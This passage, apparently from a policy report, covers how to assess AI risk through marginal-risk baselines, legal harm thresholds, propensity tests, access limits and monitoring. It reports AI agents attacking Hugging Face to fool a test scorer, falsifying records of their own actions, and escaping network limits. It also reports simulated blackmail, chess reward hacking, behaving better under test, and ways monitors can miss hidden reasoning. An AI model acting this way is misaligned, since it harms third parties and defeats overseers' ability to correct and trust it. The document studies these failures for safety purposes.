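The 400 added deaths in the worked example are a *marginal risk*, the difference the model makes compared with a baseline. Attacks happened before AI, so it would be unreasonable to blame a developer for all of them. But the size of the marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer's previous model had already raised the success rate to 0.25%, and that a rival has just released a model as capable as the new one.

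| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Deaths added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 400 |
| The developer's previous model | 0.25% | 100 |
| The rival's model | 0.3% | 0 |

All three answers are correct. If attackers can already use the rival's model, withholding this one saves nobody, and its developer can fairly say so. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company may count the models it expects from competitors as part of the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

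Total risk can also rise when no developer is reckless, and OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline guards against this. Suppose the limit is 100 added deaths a year and developers compare each new model with the best one already available. If ten models in a row each raise the success rate by 0.04 percentage points, each adds 80 expected deaths a year and passes. Together they raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and expected deaths from 200 to 1,000 a year.

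A fixed baseline would catch this at the second model, when the total added reached 160. But if three companies sell equally capable models, each model adds the same 400 deaths compared with a world without AI, and withdrawing any one model would not prevent them. A fixed baseline is therefore a good guide to how much danger has built up, while a comparison with existing models is a better guide to what one company's decision will change. Regulators need both figures. They should use the first to decide whether the industry as a whole has to slow down or improve its safeguards, because no single company can be held responsible for that total.

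They should state the increase in absolute terms, whichever baseline they use. As Koessler and her colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A model that doubled a tiny risk might deserve less attention than one that raised a common risk by 5%.

### How the law defines catastrophe

Lawmakers have begun to define the level of harm in a risk threshold. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage, then rewrote it in 2026 largely on California's model.

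In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the Californian scale. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

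| | Harm | How it must come about | How likely | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or escape from control | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer must publish how it assesses and limits the risk |
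| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | A weapon of the same kinds, or criminal conduct by the model without meaningful human intervention | "Unreasonable risk" | The developer may not release the model |
| Draft federal bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control | Foreseeable and imminent | The Commerce Department may ask a federal court to block the model |

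These amounts of harm are far below what most people would call a catastrophe for civilisation. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage without modern AI. As with compute thresholds, a low harm threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for reports and tests than as the sole ground for banning a model.

SB 53's single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage, but none of them would count. Phishing, where Murray and colleagues found the largest proportional increase, usually does its damage this way.

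None of the three gives a probability, so the outcome depends on the meaning of words such as "material" and "imminent". In the worked example, the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from about 2% to 6%. That is surely a material risk, but it may not be an imminent one, because nobody could say an attack was about to happen. If a court read the draft bill strictly, the government could be unable to block a model that added 400 expected deaths every year.

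Anthropic's own earlier proposal, in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), was broader. It suggested that an agency could act when an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards in place, and it mentioned imminent risks only as grounds for faster or temporary measures. Requiring imminence protects companies from officials who might block a model on a vague suspicion or for political reasons. But it suits dangers that can be seen coming, and a group preparing a biological weapon would try to hide its work.

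Critics focused on who would supply the evidence. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (2026), a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. He objected that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

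Bullock's objection is especially serious for risk estimates. Two honest teams' estimates can differ by a factor of ten, so an evaluator who wants repeat business could choose the lower figure without saying anything false. Anthropic anticipated the problem in June, when it suggested that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

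## Judging how the system tends to behave

SaferAI's estimates of hacking damage started from the number of people who would attack. An AI system can also cause harm that nobody asked for, and how often that happens depends on its propensities. This became a practical matter in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a test, and in September OpenAI shelved a new model because of how it behaved.

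Suppose two models each succeed in half their attempts to break into a network. Companies give each model ten million tasks in which a break-in would help. One model tries to break in once in a thousand tasks and the other once in a million. The first breaks in 5,000 times and the second five times, though both would get the same score on a hacking test.

Those numbers are invented, but even a single model's propensity can vary greatly. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the computer systems around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Testers therefore have to measure propensity for the whole system, in the setting where people will use it.

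### How to test for a tendency

Testers usually stage a scenario. They give the model a job, some tools and a situation in which a harmful action would help, then count how often it takes that action. They can repeat the scenario hundreds of times and test situations that would be too dangerous to wait for in real use, but the model may behave differently because the scenario is artificial.

An audit starts from what a model has already done. Investigators go through its actions, its written reasoning and sometimes its training records, looking for behaviour that nobody thought to test for. METR's proposed questions for audits after an incident, listed by The Decoder, include whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take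 weeks or months, and it would need deep access to the developer's records.

Records of real use are the most realistic evidence and the only kind large enough to reveal rare behaviour. Even a thousand test runs without a harmful act can't rule out a true rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful acts a day if customers gave the model a million tasks a day. But some of the harm has already happened by the time such acts appear in the records.

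### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known staged experiment, a study of *agentic misalignment*, its term for a model acting against the organisation that deploys it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested 16 leading models, its own and those of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others, as email agents in simulated companies, where each agent had access to sensitive information and could send messages without a person's approval.

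In one Anthropic scenario, emails revealed to the model that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. In a more extreme Anthropic scenario, a model could cause an executive's death. Fortune (2025) reports that most of the models took the lethal action when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the executive's plans.

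Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. In a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it added that it knew of no such case in real use of its own or anyone else's models.

The experiment shows that a model can turn to blackmail without a criminal instructing it. But the 96% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office, because an email agent there will rarely find both a threat to itself and a manager's secret in the same inbox.

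### The ape-language comparison

A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought that apes were on the verge of conversation. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

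Summerfield and his colleagues think AI researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes. In a famous example from 2023, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and browsed it for the model, which couldn't use the web itself.

They also object to missing comparisons. One study reported that models cheated at chess, but it counted unexpected moves as cheating, and those might just have been bad moves. They accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games. They also point out that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to achieve its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic's supplementary material acknowledged. We can't tell from such a study whether the model would do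 the same in a less contrived situation.

They think much of the alarm comes from the story around the test. A model told to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions, and journalists may then report that AI resists being switched off. Nobody would be frightened if a model wavered in the same way between recommending two desserts.

This is a fair criticism of claims about a machine's will to survive. It is less reassuring about danger, because the harm from inconsistent behavior depends on what the system is used for. A system that only sometimes ignores instructions is still a hazard if it runs a chemical plant, even though the same fault would be a nuisance in one that recommends desserts.

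The point about comparisons is more useful because testers can act on it. They can rerun the blackmail scenario with one change, such as adding a colleague the model can appeal to. If the blackmail rate dropped from 96% to almost nothing, companies could reduce the danger by giving their agents someone to consult. If the rate barely changed, they would have a much harder problem. Summerfield and his colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

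### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, the *flag*, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

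The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in total.

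About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release powered about 95% of these agents, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

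Agents had started leaving each other notes during training in May, and later that month an internal team noticed both the notes and forbidden internet access. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had failed to act on several such warnings.

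#### What seems to have driven the agents

The agents were trying to pass the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the same inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) says that they needed only four hours to find a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Much of what they did next was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

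METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but METR says that this was often hard to separate from the pursuit of the scorer.

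The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks on the first day without attacking anyone.

Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common and had earned rewards in a training run that contributed to the research model. It thinks the unauthorised messages resulted from training that taught models to work in teams.

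The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed.

Many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it amounted to tricking a real person. METR searched all of its approximately 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. An assessor who sees a model express ethical concern should therefore check what the model did next.

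#### What remains unknown

At least 96 transcripts contained false records of the agent's own actions. All the examples METR found were small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. METR saw little reasoning about deceiving people, although some agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions when submitting them to Hugging Face.

METR does not treat this as conclusive. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. They noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

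The agreed scope left out several questions that matter for judging the next model: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. We also don't know where the attack was heading. Early on 12 July a large group of agents, including every important coordinator METR had identified, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why.

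Part of the criticism in "Lessons from a Chimp" does not apply to this incident, because it was not an anecdote from a single conversation and nobody wrote a story to lead the agents to Hugging Face. Yet the conditions resembled those of the blackmail experiment, since the agents had a goal they could not reach legitimately and were under strong pressure to reach it anyway. OpenAI created those conditions by accident, which suggests that contrived scenarios are closer to real work than they look.

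### Other incidents and a controlled comparison

OpenAI disclosed another case in September. On the 20th, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got through a gap in the network restrictions and used a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most work that gave tools to its strongest models. Rai (2026) mentions in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system's database. METR notes that other developers' agents have reportedly set up their own message boards.

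We can't turn a list of incidents into a rate without knowing how many runs had no incident. Controlled tests can provide that rate. In late September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tasks in which a model could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's filters against hacking, completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

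It would be natural to conclude that the newer model is more than four times as inclined to attack. But these figures count completed attacks, and completing one takes skill as well as an attempt:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If both models attempted the attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, their overall success rates would still be about 29% and 6%, even though only skill would have changed. The overall success rate is the right figure for judging danger, but testers need to report attempts separately to find out whether training has made a model's behaviour worse.

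### A release stopped by behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests. The model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also described its actions inaccurately, and Rai reports that it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for reporting its work to the user.

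Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says the new model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, so lack of ability was not the problem. The improvement may be connected with the failure. Users want an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult, and Jain said it was hard to encourage this while keeping the agent within its limits. The Hugging Face agents had also been extremely persistent.

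A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for hacking, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. It then held back the successor because of how it behaved. No capability threshold could have led to both decisions, and OpenAI was right not to treat Astra's release as permission to release its successor.

However, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rates it measured or the standard the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, or whether a company short of money would have made the same one. A published limit would help, for example one stating how many unauthorised actions per 10,000 long tasks a developer will accept, with which tools and under which instructions.

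### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines behavioural tests more than most other tests, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass even if it behaves badly everywhere else.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5.5%. If a later version recognises nine tests in ten, they will measure 1.9%. Measured misbehaviour would fall by about two-thirds even though customers would see no change.

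A model can become more likely to recognise tests during training, even if no one intends it. In one experimental training run, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A rate of 20.6% would distort the results only modestly. Even if recognition suppressed all misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate in the remaining test runs would be about 1.26 times the overall rate (1 ÷ 0.794). The tenfold rise is more worrying, since a few more such training runs could leave testers with very little trustworthy evidence. A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning, and testers who count only the mentions would miss this.

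Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers have overstated the evidence for evaluation awareness. In one study, models read transcripts of conversations and identified which ones came from tests more accurately than chance. This shows that models can sort transcripts, but not that a model in the middle of a task applies the distinction to its own situation.

They are right about that study, but ExploitGym provides more direct evidence. Its agents wrote at length about the test they were taking, planned their actions around its scorer, and behaved worse as a result. A model may have reason to behave well when it recognises a test of its conduct but to cheat when it recognises a test of its ability, so testers can't assume that recognition always makes a model look safer than it is.

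Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from real tasks and checking whether the results change when they remove the obvious signs of a test. They can also compare the results with records of real use. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the tests.

### How far good behaviour can be trusted

Bad behaviour in a realistic test is strong evidence because it shows that the system will act harmfully under some conditions that could recur. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because behaviour depends on the setup. Given the hundredfold difference OpenAI measured, a model could look safe in ChatGPT's usual setup and still attack its surroundings in a research setup. Working in groups also changes behaviour. An agent that gave up on an impossible task when alone might have joined the attack if it had found a message board where hundreds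 of others were already taking part. Tests on single agents would miss this, so developers who plan to run many agents at once should test them together.

Propensity tests also provide little information about the risk of deliberate misuse. A model that does exactly what its user asks, reports its work honestly and never exceeds its authority would pass every test described here, but it could still be very useful to an extortion gang. Testers can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is a propensity too, but a determined user may find a way round the refusals.

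If someone steals the model's weights and retrains it, the behavioural results may no longer apply. The model's skill at hacking or biology would remain, so the capability results are the better guide for a stolen model.

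## Judging what the system can reach and whether people can oversee it

The main argument for judging an AI system's access before its ability is that access is easier to check and change. A hospital that installs an AI agent can't practically measure everything the agent can do, or how it would behave in every situation. But it can find out which files, accounts and networks the agent can use, because someone had to grant access to each one. It can also withdraw that access in an afternoon, whereas the developer might need months to retrain the model.

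A limit on access also works whatever the cause of the problem. An agent that can't alter patients' records can't corrupt them, whether through a criminal user's instructions, bad training or an honest mistake, so the assessor doesn't have to predict which of these to expect.

### Why the Playbook starts from access

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), argues for this order. They would prefer a method based on capabilities and propensities, but they don't think policymakers can use one yet, because researchers disagree about which abilities a system needs before people could lose control of it. For example, the 2025 International AI Safety Report lists abilities such as scheming, persuasion and hacking, while the EU's Code of Practice includes several items that are behaviours rather than abilities, such as seeking power.

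Researchers also disagree about what the abilities consist of, including whether a system must be able to copy itself to survive and spread on its own. No one has established the level at which such an ability becomes dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic set its first threshold for AI research at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind set its own at a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of losing control. There is also no agreed way to judge several partial abilities together.

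These complaints are fair when applied to loss of control, but they are weaker against a threshold for biological weapons, where the path from ability to harm is easier to trace.

Stix and colleagues therefore look at the model's surroundings, starting with the *deployment context*, which is the setting where the model is used and the job it does there. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses a very different risk from the same model in a targeting system. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They include critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research in this group. They would rule out a few uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

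Within a context, they look at affordances and permissions. An affordance gives the system the technical means to act, and a permission gives it the authority. An agent might be able to open a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. For each affordance, the operator should ask whether the job requires it, work out every action it enables, and use permissions to block as many harmful ones as possible. Permissions should follow *least privilege*, the established computer security rule that a program gets only the authority its task needs. Permission to run any code on a machine deserves particular care, because the agent can then act without its user knowing.

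### One model in three jobs

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses the same model in three ways.

As a chat assistant, the model checks the total on an invoice that a clerk has pasted in. A mistake causes the firm to overpay only if the clerk believes the answer and sends the money.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI system as a coding agent, without internet access, to repair its stock-control program. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on Codex, a real agent of this kind. Codex can change most files in its project but not the ones that hold its own settings, and it has no network connection. It can read widely elsewhere on the computer, because programming tools depend on files outside the project, and some of those files may contain secret access keys. The wholesaler could still end up with a faulty program, so a person should review the changes before anyone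 relies on them. The restrictions also make the agent less useful, since it can't download software it needs without further permission.

In the third job, the model has payment and administrator rights, and it orders stock and manages staff accounts by itself. Stix and colleagues cite two real errors that show what could go wrong. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. Another system deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code. Stix and colleagues class both errors as "deviations", a step below loss of control, because the harm was limited and easy to contain.

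The wholesaler can estimate some of its possible losses. If the agent may spend up to $500 at a time with no daily limit, a fault that repeats 1,000 times overnight could cost $500,000. With a daily limit of $2,000 and an accountant who checks the payments every morning, the same fault would cost about $2,000. But administrator rights may let the agent change the limit, and then the loss could exceed $2,000. The firm should keep the controls on the agent in an account that the agent can't use.

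Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Requiring a person to approve every action can leave too little time for review. If the agent asks for 1,000 approvals in an eight-hour day, one reviewer has less than 29 seconds for each. If the firm lets routine actions through and sends only the 20 most important to the reviewer, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each.

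### What written reasoning lets overseers see

Developers increasingly use other AI models to monitor the actions that no person reviews. How well this works depends on *monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Reasoning here means the model's written chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can raise the alarm before the cheating starts. Otherwise, the monitor can judge only the model's actions, and many actions are ambiguous. An agent that opens a file of passwords might be repairing a login page or preparing to misuse the passwords. METR could work out why the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted as they did largely because the agents had written down so much of their reasoning.

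Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will miss five harmful actions a day and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in a thousand will be real, so the company needs a second stage to separate the real alerts from the false ones. OpenAI built one in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Simple classifiers flag suspicious activity, and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning, actions and use of tools.

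If the models write down less of what they are doing and the monitor catches only 60% of the harmful actions, it will miss 40 a day instead of five. The total number of alerts will hardly change, so the staff may not notice.

A model's written reasoning may become less reliable for several reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it doesn't necessarily explain the computation that produced the action. Training can also weaken the connection between the reasoning and the action. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it will cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing it. A more capable model may also need to write less, because it can do more of the work without intermediate steps.

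In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. It gave no figures and didn't mention GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has published a figure on how well Astra's written reasoning stays hidden from users. It hides the full text because other developers could train their own models on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of attempts on the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which had stronger safeguards. The lower rate is good for security, but hiding the reasoning means that customers see only a summary of it and have to rely on OpenAI to monitor the rest.

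### Monitorability as the condition for going further

OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits that it would base partly on perplexity, and it wants monitorability to be the main test for passing the first one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman also says he expects monitorability and alignment to be the immediate limits on progress.

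A good argument supports this choice. Jakub Pachocki concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear in its next models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A capability threshold can't cover an ability that nobody has thought of, but a good monitor might still detect a model using it to do harm. Pachocki also expects today's methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse, which would leave developers more dependent on watching what models do.

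OpenAI's chief scientist gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the milestone his proposal would require developers to reach. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, a company could declare that it had met the condition whenever it wanted to proceed. Monitoring also achieves little if people don't act on what it finds, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

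Outsiders have begun to check part of this. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the plan of Apollo Research, which will have six people there for four months. They will test, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, which a monitorability condition would need to establish. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

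Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. Von Arx's criticism is reasonable because staff may know of a monitor's failures that were never formally recorded.

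### Four layers, three stages

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI set out how it combines monitoring with other protections. It uses four layers:

- *Alignment* is training that makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely.
- *Sandboxing* limits what the model can access.
- *Blocking safeguards* stop particular requests or actions.
- *Monitoring* detects trouble so that people can intervene.

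The balance between the layers changes as a model moves through three stages, with a safety review before each move.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
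| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it | Alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. The pause after September's network breach lasted 11 days, and OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

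The switch can stop an agent in 35 seconds, but someone has to give the order first. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August was designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. An agent that takes one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time and 35 more after the order to stop. Faster alerts would therefore help more than a faster switch.

Several layers of protection are safer than one only to the extent that they fail independently. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If two of them, such as the sandbox and the monitor, always fail together, the figure rises to one in 1,000. A model with exceptional hacking skill makes such shared failures more likely, because much of the protection is software.

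Once a model is deployed internally, employees can let it reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its code, so its access widens just as OpenAI begins to depend more on its alignment. The evidence for alignment comes largely from behavioural tests, which a model may recognise as tests. The review before internal deployment therefore deserves at least as much outside attention as the decision to release a product, although the public sees only the release.

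### Subtracting control from capability

Sienicki and Sienicki proposed in October 2026 to express the relation between ability and oversight as a *capability-control gap*:

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control)

*C*(AI) stands for what the AI can do that matters in a given deployment. *C*(control) is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt the AI. The formula reflects the sensible idea that a more capable system needs better control, but the paper warns that the two quantities have no common scale and that converting both to scores between 0 and 1 wouldn't create one.

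An invented assessment with scores out of 100 shows why the warning matters.

| | Capability | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| Biology | 40 | 90 | −50 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | −10 |

Control is ahead on average, even though the safeguards against hacking are badly inadequate. If a stricter assessor marked every control score down by a fifth, the average control score would fall to 56 and the overall gap would become +4, without any change in the system. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping separate requirements for different kinds of failure and use *G* only as shorthand.

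Even with a sound scale, knowing whether the gap was rising or falling wouldn't be enough to tell whether a system was safe. A gap that rises from −50 to −45 may still leave plenty of protection, while a constant gap of +30 remains dangerous.

Their idea of *control lag* is easier to use because it compares two lengths of time: the interval between important changes to a system, and the time people need to assess each change and respond. If a company gives its agent a new tool every month and a proper review takes three months, about three unreviewed tools will be in use at any time. The company can remove the lag by switching on each tool only after its review.

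### Where the access test runs out

An AI system's access is easier to verify than almost anything else about it. An auditor can read the list of permissions and have someone attempt a forbidden action from the system's account, and neither check depends on how the model behaves.

But the list of permissions tends to grow. The wholesaler's agent saves more work if it can make payments, and a competitor may already let its own agent do so. Stix and colleagues expect such economic and strategic pressure to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They consider it implausible that society will avoid this, and they add that solving alignment wouldn't rule out ordinary malfunctions. Their argument is theoretical and gives no probabilities, so it is more a reason for vigilance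 than a forecast. A simple precaution is to compare an agent's permissions with those it had a year earlier and ask who approved each addition.

Restrictions also don't bind anyone who runs their own copy of a model from published weights, so the assessor should assume that some users will give such a model every affordance within their means. Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a rival can train another model on the first one's answers, and OpenAI warns that the new model may acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards.

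Finally, deciding how strong a restriction needs to be requires knowing what the system can do. Stix and colleagues accept that much more advanced systems might bypass the limits they recommend, and a sandbox that contains one version of a model may not contain the next.

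## Judging the society that receives the system

Limits on access deal with one system at a time. They don't address whether a hospital could keep treating patients after a successful attack, or what would happen if thousands of firms each gave their AI agents a little more authority. Some writers think the greater danger lies in the society that receives AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect society to absorb AI much as it absorbed electricity, as long as it invests in its defences. Others fear that people could lose control to AI even if no single system ever did anything alarming.

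### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new laws or a scientific breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish ability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can control how much power AI gains from them.

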